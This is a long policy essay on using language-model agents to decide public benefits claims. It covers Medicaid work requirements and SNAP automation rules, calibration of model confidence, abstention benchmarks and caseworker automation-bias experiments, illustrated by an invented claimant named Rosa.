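The Medicaid work requirement in the 2025 law is the largest new test of these choices in the United States. It applies to adults who became eligible under the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which extended Medicaid to more people on low incomes. These adults must normally show 80 hours a month of work or another approved activity, or prove that they are exempt. According to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026), 44 state programs will have to re-examine millions of people by January 2027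 and check eligibility at least twice a year. Six state agencies have committed to using AI for this, and 21 more are considering it.

More frequent checks create more chances for error. If a state wrongly ends coverage for 2% of eligible people at each check, two independent checks a year will wrongly end it for nearly 4%.

Some exemptions require much more judgement than others. Stanford Health Policy describes an article by Mello and Nagireddy, who think AI is well suited to looking up a county's unemployment rate or checking whether someone is enrolled in part of Medicare. They also think language models can extract facts from a scanned payslip or a doctor's notes, approve clear cases and flag uncertain ones for a person to review. They are more cautious about "medical frailty", which depends on whether a serious or complex condition significantly impairs someone's ability to work.

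That suggests a default in which the agent could grant an exemption when a reliable record clearly establishes it, but would never reject one itself. If a doctor's note gives a diagnosis but doesn't mention work, the agent could ask the doctor whether the patient can manage about 20 hours a week, then refer the case with the answer. The doctor may have written the note for another purpose, so the lack of any mention of work is not evidence that the patient can work.

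The law provides limited provisional coverage. If a state can't confirm that someone has met the requirement, it must give her 30 days to show that she has or that she is exempt, and an existing enrollee stays covered during that time. Mello and Nagireddy expect that states setting up their tools will still have to choose between reducing wrongful terminations and reducing the risk of federal enforcement for keeping ineligible people enrolled. An agency worried about federal enforcement may be tempted to treat an unanswered letter as proof that someone isn't working.

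### What software may do alone in SNAP

The memo that the USDA Food and Nutrition Service sent to states in February 2025 describes bots in several states that complete periodic reports with no changes and, by default, pass everything else to a worker. Similarly, a bot in New Mexico registers an application if the applicant is already in the eligibility system and leaves the others to staff. Georgia's phone and online assistants accept reports of a new address or household member, then flag the case for a worker to make any update that needs judgement.

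The memo defines bots as software that follows "rule-based, non-discretionary logic". USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already similarly distinguished AI from automation that only carries out rules written by people. States need advance approval for AI, and also for tools that flag case records for more review than the normal process requires. In the request, a state has to explain the likely effects on program access, staff duties, security and privacy, and how it will monitor accuracy over time.

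This is a sensible division for simple software. A bot can reliably check whether a household ticked "no change" and filled in every field. Because it can't check whether the report is accurate, the state is in effect approving these reports on the household's word.

A language-model agent could notice more, but that might make things worse. Suppose a state receives 10,000 no-change reports and an agent finds small oddities in 8% of them. Workers would get 800 extra tasks, many about differences of $50 or less that states should not verify under SNAP rules. The agent therefore needs lists of which doubts to raise and which to ignore.

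The exception in the memo is the Texas bot that sends an adverse notice when a death record matches the only person in a household. An exact match shows that the record and the case have the same identifying details, but the record could be wrong. The notice harms nobody if the person has died, but if she is alive, it may be her only warning before her food benefits stop.

For at least some death matches, *EES Policy No. 21-02-02* from the Kansas welfare department (DCF) has staff first ask the household for verification within 10 days. If the household doesn't reply, staff remove the person from the case and adjust the benefit. Asking is especially useful in a larger household, where relatives can answer and would lose money if the record were wrong.

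The Texas rule is probably acceptable for a bot because the match is exact, the category is narrow and a correct decision does no harm. Few other adverse actions meet those conditions. A wage record can be accurate and still describe a job that ended last month. A verified fact can also be too incomplete to act on. In a USDA example, a household proves that a new member has moved in but doesn't report that person's income, so the state has to contact the household before it can change the benefit.

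### Whether a lenient default invites fraud

If people learn that an agency pays while it checks, some may file false claims to collect the first payment, especially online, where someone could submit claims in bulk under stolen names. This is a good reason to verify identity before paying anything, as SNAP does.

Payment caps also reduce the temptation to make false claims. Suppose someone who makes a false claim keeps the money unless a random check catches her, and then she must repay it plus a $1,200 penalty. If she can collect one month's $300, a false claim stops being profitable on average once the agency checks at least 20% of claims, because 300/(300 + 1,200) is 0.20. If she could collect $3,600 over a year, the agency would have to check at least 75%. A short provisional period therefore lets an agency deter fraud with far fewer checks.

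The real effect would be less exact, because many people don't know the odds of a check. An agency may also be unable to prove intent, or to collect a penalty from someone who has no money or has disappeared. Still, the calculation suggests that capping the payment is more useful than demanding complete proof from everyone at the start.

Checks should be random because an agent that chose whom to check could keep checking the groups it already suspected. SNAP's rules also limit selective checking. States must verify questionable information, but their guidelines for what counts as questionable can't depend on race, religion or national origin. If a state chooses to verify information that isn't questionable and that federal rules don't require it to check, it must do so across the state or a whole area, not just for particular households. SNAP's quality control reviews are already a lawful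 form of random check, and a household that refuses to cooperate with a reviewer loses its benefit.

If random checks found that many provisional payments were going to people who didn't qualify, the agency could shorten the provisional period or require one more fact at the start. It would have evidence for the change, and it could keep the default for groups in which it found few problems.

### A default for each kind of doubt

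The table gives a recommended action for each decision and source of doubt. SNAP's rules apply except where the table mentions Australia. Actions marked "law" rest mainly on a legal rule, those marked "evidence" rest mainly on results from real systems, and those marked "judgement" are choices an agency could reasonably make differently. In every case, the agent should first check whether the doubt could change the result, and carry on if it couldn't.

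| Source of doubt | New claim | Renewal | Ending a benefit | Raising a debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Ask, and help the household get it. Pay first if it qualifies for fast service. (Law) | Renew without it if income is steady and nothing looks wrong. Otherwise ask. (Law) | Keep paying and try the employer or another source. Silence is weak evidence. (Judgement) | Seek the record from its source. Australian law requires evidence for each fortnight's debt. (Law) |
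| Conflicting records | Fetch or ask for the fact that would settle it. The household must have a chance to explain. **Rosa's claim.** (Law) | Ask only about the conflict. Unchanged facts don't need new proof. (Law) | Verify the outside record first. A wage record alone is not proof. (Law) | Refer, with the lowest overpayment that every version of the facts supports. (Judgement) |
| Unclear rule | Refer with both readings. The agent shouldn't pick one silently. (Judgement) | Refer early, so that a worker can decide before the award expires. (Judgement) | Refer and keep paying. The agency is proposing the change. (Judgement) | Refer and hold similar debts. Robodebt repeated one legal error across a whole program. (Evidence) |
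| Choice left to an official | Refer with the facts. The rules give this choice to a person. (Law) | Refer only if the relevant facts have changed. Repeating the choice adds delay. (Judgement) | Refer. State staff must make the eligibility decision. (Law) | Refer. In Australia an official can decide not to demand repayment. (Law) |
| Agent's own mistake | Reread the original before asking for anything. Agents have entered wrong information in tests. (Evidence) | Compare the reading with last year's file. A sudden jump may be a misread figure. (Judgement) | Have a worker open the original before any notice goes out. (Judgement) | Have a worker recalculate from the original records. Most of Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong. (Evidence) |

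Rosa is making a new claim and her records conflict, so the agent should ask her old employer for the date of her last payment. In the same week it should ask Rosa for a bank statement showing when the wages stopped, in case the employer doesn't answer. If either reply shows that the job ended and her other facts are in order, the agent can recommend approval. If neither settles whether the job ended, the agent should refer her claim to an eligibility worker with any replies attached. It should not treat the employer's silence as a reason to deny her claim.

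## Measuring how sure the agent is

The agent can follow these defaults only if it can tell uncertain cases from clear ones, and applying the thresholds requires a value for p, the probability that the claimant is entitled. The agent's wording doesn't provide that value. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, so it can write "Rosa still works for this employer" as smoothly from an outdated record as from yesterday's payslip. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns how people express confidence without learning how often those people are right. Later training can make this worse. Developers often reward a model for answers that a second model scores highly, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these scoring models favor confident answers whether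 or not they are correct.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent marks each of 1,000 claims as 90% likely to be valid. If it is well calibrated, about 900 of them will be valid. If the agency checks and finds that only 780 are, the agent is overconfident.

With the approval threshold at 0.80, the agent approves all 1,000 claims. Its confidence of 0.90 implies 100 wrongful payments, but it makes 220. On the earlier scale, where a wrongful payment costs 250 and a referral costs 50, the average cost per approval is 55 instead of the expected 25. Referring all the claims would cost slightly less. The threshold is fine, but the agent's confidence should be 0.78 instead of 0.90.

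The agency can correct for this by treating a stated 0.90 as 0.78, or by using a standard method such as temperature scaling, which adjusts all the agent's probabilities by one factor chosen to fit cases with known answers. Both methods need many carefully checked cases. Even with 1,000 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 75% and 81%, so the check shows that the agent is overconfident but doesn't quite establish that these claims belong below the threshold.

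A well-calibrated agent can still be useless. If 60% of claims are valid, an agent that gives every claim a 60% chance of being valid is perfectly calibrated but can't tell valid claims from invalid ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell claims apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An agent that is 90% sure scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

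ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Someone who guessed among the four options and honestly claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being newer than some Google models that beat it, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration. The questions covered things like precise arithmetic and where a marble goes when someone flips a mug, and the scores may not carry over to benefit files.

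### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest method is to ask the agent for a probability along with its answer. This takes almost no extra computation and can be done with any model. But models tend to give figures near the top of the scale regardless of how accurate they are, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), and the wording of the request can change the figure considerably. If an agent gives a figure of 95% on nearly every file, a threshold of 80% will let nearly every file through.

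Another option is to run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If an agent reads a payslip ten times and gets $1,400 eight times and $8,400 twice, agreement is 80%. For written answers, a method called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "she left in May" and "the job ended in May" count as the same. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Repeated runs can reveal an unstable reading, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. All ten runs on Rosa's file would find the same $2,400 in the wage database, even if the record was out of date.

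Agreement also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a variant that takes the most common answer and averages the confidence levels stated with that answer. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.6 percentage points on questions like those in the training data and 30.5 points on other questions.

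Before choosing each word, a model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and some systems let the agency read these token probabilities. Suppose an agent is about to state its confidence and has a 60% probability of writing a figure in the nineties and a 40% probability of writing one in the sixties. It would usually write something like 95%. Weighting each range's midpoint by its probability gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 0.83, which preserves some of the doubt. This needs no extra runs, but many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, and the further training that makes models helpful tends to make them less accurate. Studies disagree about whether using them works better than simply asking the agent how confident it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which method does better can depend on how researchers measure calibration,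 even when the answers are identical, so an agency should compare the methods on its own files.

An agency could also train a second model, a checker, to predict whether the agent's answer is right. It might learn that the agent often misreads handwritten payslips. Some checkers use signals from inside the agent's model, which requires access to its internals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports that using such signals to correct a model's stated confidence reduced calibration error. A checker trained on past cases needs many with known correct answers. Past decisions are a poor substitute because they can be wrong. If workers used to wrongly deny people whose employers ignored letters, a checker trained on those denials would rate the same mistake as correct.

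Conformal prediction turns the agent's probabilities into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose an agency has 999 past claims with known outcomes and will accept errors in 10% of cases. It looks up the probability the agent gave to the correct answer on each claim, ranks these from highest to lowest, and takes the 900th as its cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.15, the agent keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new claim with 0.95 for "eligible" and 0.05 for "ineligible", the agent keeps only "eligible" and can act on it. For a claim with 0.60 and 0.40, it keeps both answers and has to ask for more information or refer the claim. If new claims resemble the old ones, the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

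This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a set that contains both answers can't be wrong. Suppose the sets for 40% of claims contain both answers and 10% of all sets are wrong. All the errors fall among the other 60%, so the agent is wrong on one in six of the claims it decides alone. The method needs no extra runs, but the guarantee no longer holds if the rules or the mix of claims change.

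### Doubt about facts, rules and readings

An agent can't decide what to do next from a single confidence figure. Suppose it is 95% sure it has read a claim's documents correctly, 90% sure it has understood the rule and 70% sure of a disputed fact. If the claim is valid only when the agent is right about all three, and these doubts are independent, its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.60. Rereading the documents could raise that to at most 0.63. A phone call that confirmed the fact would raise it to about 0.86.

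The agent therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of doubt. To test its reading, it can extract the figures again, preferably with a different model, and compare both results with the original page. To test its understanding of a rule, it can write out each plausible interpretation, calculate the result under each, and refer the case if the results differ. To estimate its doubt about a fact, it needs outside information, such as how often a database is wrong, because rereading won't show whether Rosa has left her job.

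*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) supports measuring separately whether a question can be answered and whether the agent's answer is likely to be wrong. In tests on five fairly small models, the signal that identified unanswerable questions differed from the one that predicted wrong answers. An agent that measures only its uncertainty about the answer could fail to notice when a file lacks the necessary evidence.

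### Letting coded rules do the calculation

It is easier to measure how sure the agent is when the model extracts facts from documents and conversation and ordinary code applies the rules to them. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioral health organizations, uses GPT-4 to extract details such as age, monthly income and savings, then passes them to fixed formulas that assess eligibility. Such code can also show which missing fact would change the result.

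*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) describes ProADA, a system in which a language model turns a benefit program's plain-English requirements into a short piece of code. The code first runs on an empty record of the household. When it reaches a fact it doesn't have, it stops with an error that names the fact. A second model turns the error into a question, converts the person's reply into an allowed value and stores it. The code then runs again, and the cycle continues until it returns a decision. ProADA never asks about facts that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

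The researchers tested ProADA on 82 benefits and other opportunities in New York City, with a language model playing the claimants. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of households marked eligible that are eligible) with recall (the share of eligible households that the system finds). ProADA scored 56.2, compared with 42.2 for the best system without generated code. GPT-4o working through the rules step by step scored 35.7, about the same as random guessing at 36.3. ProADA reached 57.5 with Claude 3.7 writing the code but fell to 19.9 with a smaller Qwen model, so the design depends heavily on correct code.

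A score of 56.2 is too low for deciding claims, and a system with that score could miss many eligible households. An earlier version of the paper by Toles and colleagues reports 71.3% precision and only 39.0% recall for a similar setup, tested on households chosen to cover unusual combinations of rules. At that recall, the system would have missed 61 out of 100 eligible households.

ProADA also stores only one value for each fact. It would accept Rosa's statement that she had left her job, because it cannot also store a wage record that contradicts her. A benefits agent would need to store the source and date of each value and treat an unresolved conflict as a missing fact. In Rosa's case, the code would then stop when it needed the date of her last payment from the old employer.

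People still need to check the code, including its intermediate steps. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests of rule-based decisions and found a tax program with two errors that canceled out. It counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption, but it passed because the total was still the correct $4,000. For a taxpayer with no dependents, it would presumably have allowed no exemption instead of $2,000.

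### Whether models know when not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. The researchers created some of these by deleting the background from math problems, leaving only the final question. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. In two models, extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. These models often invented the missing details, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written standing instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

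Those models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well behind. Newer models can be much better at declining instead of giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that measures how often a model does give a wrong answer, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In current results from Artificial Analysis, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, probably because it declines often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The test's overall score doesn't penalize declining, but when an agent declines a case, the agency has to pay for the referral and the claimant has to wait.

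Knowing when one has forgotten a fact is also different from noticing that a file lacks one. DAPLab's *TaxLab* comes closer to testing the second skill. It gives agents 55 invented US tax cases with some facts held back, and a simulated taxpayer reveals those facts only if the agent asks for them specifically. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases. Some of the remaining errors presumably came from misapplied rules, so the figure doesn't show how often agents failed to ask. The seven models tested in *HoosierHelp* (2026) did much worse at finding local social services when the user's requirements contradicted one another.

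These tests don't fully match an agency's needs. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has no separate category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. In a benefits office, a worker could settle such a case from the existing file, but would need to write or call if evidence were missing. Test designers can also disagree about when a question has an answer. In another test, Xiao and Cai found two records with identical visible information where the correct response was "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other.

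### Results on benefits questions

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions that SNAP clients might ask and grades the replies against criteria checked by policy experts. By October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of the criteria. A language model graded the replies. Experts checked 124 of its judgements and found 15 too strict and 7 too lenient, so the true scores may be a few points higher.

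In a June study, models met an average of 28.2% of the criteria in a single reply. Web search raised this to 32.7%, a conversation with follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%, and both together raised it to 58.4%. Some of the gain from conversation may come from having more replies in which to cover the criteria, but the result fits the idea that missing facts about the household cause many of the errors.

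Vals AI doesn't ask for probabilities, so its scores can't show whether the models would have given their weak answers lower probabilities. In one encouraging published conversation, a client asked how long unused benefits stay on a Missouri payment card. The model found two methods that federal rules allow, said it couldn't confirm which one Missouri used, and advised planning around the stricter one, which turned out to be Missouri's. An agency could measure a model's confidence more systematically by asking for a probability with each answer to the 500 questions in *SNAP scenarios*, which reflect the types of error found in national quality checks.

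Even if a model's follow-up questions improve, they may be no better than those staff already write. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Colorado trial on past unemployment claims in which a model drafted questions for staff to edit. Staff liked the tool, but their work was no better or faster than that of colleagues without it.

### What averages hide

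The 1,000 claims marked 90% sure, of which 780 were valid, might include 900 from common types of household and 100 from unusual ones. If 738 of the common group (82%) and 42 of the unusual group (42%) were valid, the agent should approve the common group and refer the unusual one. An agency that looked only at the overall rate would refer all the claims at 78% and might approve them all at 85%.

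Such gaps are realistic. In TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. Toles and colleagues found that models without generated code often asked only about the person in the conversation, not the rest of the family. This omission would matter most for large or complicated households.

An agent may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. It might read English payslips well but mistake "acumulado", the running total on a Spanish payslip, for the month's pay. *ConfidenceBench* and *SNAP scenarios* are both in English, so good results on them are little evidence that an agent avoids such errors.

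Recent rule changes can also make a model's confidence misleading. Vals AI found that models scored lower on questions about new SNAP rules, such as those on immigrants' eligibility. If an income limit rises from $2,000 to $2,100, an agency can change one line of code the same day. But a model relying on memory may keep using the old limit with the same confidence, and a calibration check run before the change won't reveal the error.

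An agency should therefore check calibration separately for each of these groups, though some will have too few cases for a reliable estimate. If 8 of 10 checked cases are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to well over 90%. Until more cases accumulate, it is safer to refer cases from these small groups without relying on the agent's confidence figure.

### Estimating Rosa's probability

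For Rosa, p depends mainly on how often the wage database still lists jobs that have ended. Her program is invented, so the rates have to be assumptions. Suppose 90% of claimants who say they have left a job really have. The database still lists 15% of the jobs that have ended, and it correctly lists 90% of the jobs that continue. Among 1,000 claimants who say they have left a job, the results would be:

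| | Database lists the job | Database doesn't list it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has left the job | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Still has the job | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Rosa is one of the 225 people whose job is still listed. Of these, 135 have left, so the probability that she has left is 135/225, or 0.60. If her other facts are in order, her p is also 0.60. An agent might mistakenly give her a 15% chance of telling the truth because the database is out of date for only 15% of ended jobs, but this ignores how many claimants have left their jobs.

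The assumed share of ended jobs that the database still lists, 15%, could be badly wrong without changing what the agent should do. With the other assumptions fixed, any share between about 0.5% and 40% keeps p between the denial threshold of 0.05 and the approval threshold of 0.80. The dates matter more. If the latest wage record covers a month before Rosa says she left, it doesn't contradict her, and p goes back to about 0.90.

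New evidence changes the estimate in the same way. Suppose 95% of people who have left their jobs could provide a bank statement showing that the wages stopped, and so could 10% of those still employed, because their pay now goes to another account. If Rosa sends such a statement, p rises to about 0.93, and the agent can recommend approval. But suppose 30% of employers ignore the agency's letter, whether or not the person still works for them. If Rosa's old employer doesn't reply, p stays at 0.60.

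## Referring a case so that a person decides it

Suppose the agent's two letters about Rosa's claim don't resolve it. Her old employer doesn't reply, and Rosa explains that it paid her on a prepaid card she has thrown away, so her bank statement can't show when the wages stopped. Her p is still 0.60, and the agent refers her to an eligibility worker. If the worker skims the agent's summary and clicks "agree", the agency pays for the referral, but the agent has still effectively decided the claim.

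### Who may decide a SNAP claim

The Food and Nutrition Act requires merit personnel to certify SNAP households, which means deciding that they qualify. Merit personnel are civil servants whom the state hires and promotes on merit. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised that states could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. According to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo to states dated May 14, states can ask to test the use of other staff in a demonstration project while the department reviews the SNAP rule.

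Staff outside the merit system are already allowed to screen applications, help people apply and get proof. If Rosa were claiming SNAP, a contractor could phone her old employer, but a civil servant would normally have to decide the claim.

The memo is about people and doesn't mention AI, so it gives an agent no authority to certify anyone. Ho and colleagues argue that under current federal rules, an understaffed state may have to break either the merit rule or the deadline for deciding claims. A state could formally comply with both by having a civil servant approve one of the agent's proposals every minute. How well this would protect claimants depends on what people do when a machine has already suggested an answer.

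### The caseworker experiment

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how machine suggestions affect people who do benefits work. The participants were 125 outreach caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people claim benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California and was asked not to look anything up. The questions reflected common errors in real SNAP cases, and two quality control experts confirmed the correct answer to each.

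A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers fixed the accuracy of these suggestions in advance, at ten levels from 53% to 100%, by showing either a correct or an incorrect suggestion that a language model had written earlier.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
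| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, partly because the questions were difficult. But caseworkers with nearly perfect suggestions still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. On hard questions, those with perfect suggestions answered only 65% correctly, although they would have scored 100% by copying every suggestion.

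They also followed bad advice. On easy questions, accuracy was 75% without a suggestion and about 30% with a wrong one. Gosciak and colleagues call this a two-thirds reduction, though it is closer to 60%. The figure is rough because only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they had, so ordinary mistakes may cause a smaller drop.

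The caseworkers apparently couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate didn't differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. The suggestions also saved almost no time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

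Eligibility workers would probably do better on their own, because they have more SNAP training and handle fewer programs. They can also open the file and phone the claimant, which the participants could not. About 37% of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention.

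### How officials treat automated advice

Other experiments have found less automation bias. In Dutch experiments, people evaluated a teacher after seeing a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither automation bias nor this effect of ethnicity. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful.

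*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with members of the public. Participants made their own judgement before seeing the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, though they also had more chances to do so if most of the advice was correct.

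*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff at a US child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. The staff presumably had other information about each family to compare with the score.

In Polish job centres, by contrast, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Yet 44% of local centres told a government evaluation that the software was useless in their daily work. Most clerks lacked time to consider each decision in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

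That fear is reasonable when an office reviews only the decisions in which staff overruled the computer. A clerk who accepts a bad result can blame the software, but one who wrongly overrules it has to answer for the mistake herself. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found something similar among American bail judges, who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, apart from any effect of the algorithm's prediction. Albright attributes this to the recommendation making a mistake less damaging for the judge. An agent's recommendation to deny could protect an eligibility worker in the same way.

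In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that explanations and training don't fix the problem. The policies can also shift blame for a faulty system onto frontline staff. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that its planned oversight works.

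The child welfare staff's overrides suggest that review can still be useful, but Green is right to demand evidence, and an agency can gather it cheaply. Before launch, it can give its own workers cases with known answers, attach some deliberately wrong suggestions, and count how many of those the workers catch.

The agency has to do much of this work itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that builds a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to be aware of automation bias. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the organization using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as motivation and how the office organizes its work.

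### What to show the worker

The agency first has to decide whether the worker should see the agent's suggestion. In the caseworker experiment, caseworkers got 75% of easy questions right without a suggestion, 85.4% with a correct suggestion and 29.7% with an incorrect one. If x is the chance that a suggestion is right, their accuracy with a suggestion was 85.4% × x + 29.7% × (1 − x). By this rough calculation, suggestions helped only if x was above about 81%.

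| Question | Accuracy alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Suggestion helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The better people are on their own, the more accurate a suggestion has to be before it helps them. An agent refers the cases it is least sure about, so its suggestions on those cases will be less accurate than its suggestions overall. A suggestion with a 60% chance of being right would help a worker who finds the case hard but make one who finds it easy less accurate. The percentages come from 35 questions, so an agency should measure its own.

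A compromise is to show the evidence first and the suggestion only after the worker has recorded a provisional answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which forcing people to decide first reduced overreliance, although they preferred and trusted designs that didn't. Staff will probably find the extra step irritating, but it is worth keeping for referred cases. Recording the provisional answer also lets the agency see when a suggestion led a worker to change a right answer to a wrong one.

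The worker also needs to know exactly what is in doubt. Dutch reviewers who were given an unexplained risk score did not. If the agent writes "Income discrepancy, please review", she has to repeat its whole search, but if it asks "Did this job end before June?", she knows what to find out. The evidence that precise questions help is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, and a precise question makes the task simpler. However, she may look only where the agent points and miss a payslip it misread elsewhere, so she needs the original documents as well as the agent's account of them.

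Setting out the best case for each outcome should make it harder to accept one answer without thinking. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes research holding that a good explanation shows why one answer is right rather than another. This gives the idea some support but doesn't test whether benefits staff decide more accurately, and Green's doubts about explanations apply here too. A language model can also write a persuasive argument for a hopeless position, so each point should cite a page in the file, and the note should leave a side blank if there is no evidence for it.

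The case for hiding the risk score is more contested. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm would have done on the cases where they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Hiding an accurate score could therefore make decisions worse.

But a bail judge has to predict what a defendant will do, and a score based on many past defendants may contain information the judge lacks. An eligibility worker usually has to establish a past fact, such as when Rosa's job ended. She can't get that date from a score, which may only repeat the wage record. The agency can use the score to choose cases for review, then keep it off the worker's screen until she has recorded her answer.

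Finally, the worker should give a written reason whether or not she agrees with the agent. If only disagreement requires one, agreeing is the easier way to finish a case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. People also examine a decision more thoroughly when they feel accountable for it, according to *Computer Says No* (2021). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording reasons for both agreement and disagreement, and ensuring that overriding the system doesn't harm anyone's career.

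A written reason can also become a formality, particularly if the agent drafts it. Copying is harder if the form asks which page or phone call settled the matter. The form should be short, because two minutes a case adds about 67 hours of work a month for 2,000 referrals.

### Rosa's referral note

Here is a note the agent could send on July 14. Rosa filed her claim on July 1, and the program, which is invented for this example, has a 30-day limit.

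| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Rosa still work for her old employer? |
| Why it matters | If the job has ended, her income is $1,500 a month and she qualifies for $300. If it continues, she is over the $2,000 limit. Her other facts are in order. |
| Best case that it ended | Rosa gave May 29 as her last day on the form (page 2) and again in her message of July 6 (page 9). Payslips from her current job show full weekday shifts since June 1 (pages 11–12). |
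| Best case that it continues | The wage database lists $2,400 from the old employer for June, after the date she gave (page 14). |
| No help either way | The employer has not answered a letter of July 3. Rosa's bank statement shows no wages from this employer in any month, because it paid her on a prepaid card. |
| Not yet tried | Phone the employer's payroll office and ask whether the June figure is late pay for May. Help Rosa get a statement from the card company. |
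| Decide by | July 31. If nobody has decided by then, a supervisor takes over and provisional payments start. |
| Worker's answer | Ended, continues or can't tell, with a reason and the page or call that supports it. |

The note leaves out the agent's estimate of 0.60 and the risk score of 90. It also gives the worker a possible explanation for the whole conflict, which is that an employer that pays in arrears could report May's wages in June. The worker might be able to settle this with one phone call.

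If the worker still can't tell whether Rosa's old job ended, she has to make a judgement, and the agent should not make it for her. She might accept Rosa's signed statement as the best evidence available, particularly if Rosa's new shifts overlap with her old ones. The agency should record that the decision was based on limited evidence, so that nobody later mistakes it for proof that the job ended.

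### Which cases a person should get

In the approach described so far, the agent refers a case when its confidence is too low. That can waste a worker's time if she finds the case just as hard. Learning to defer is a method for choosing which cases to refer, based on where a person is likely to do better than the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

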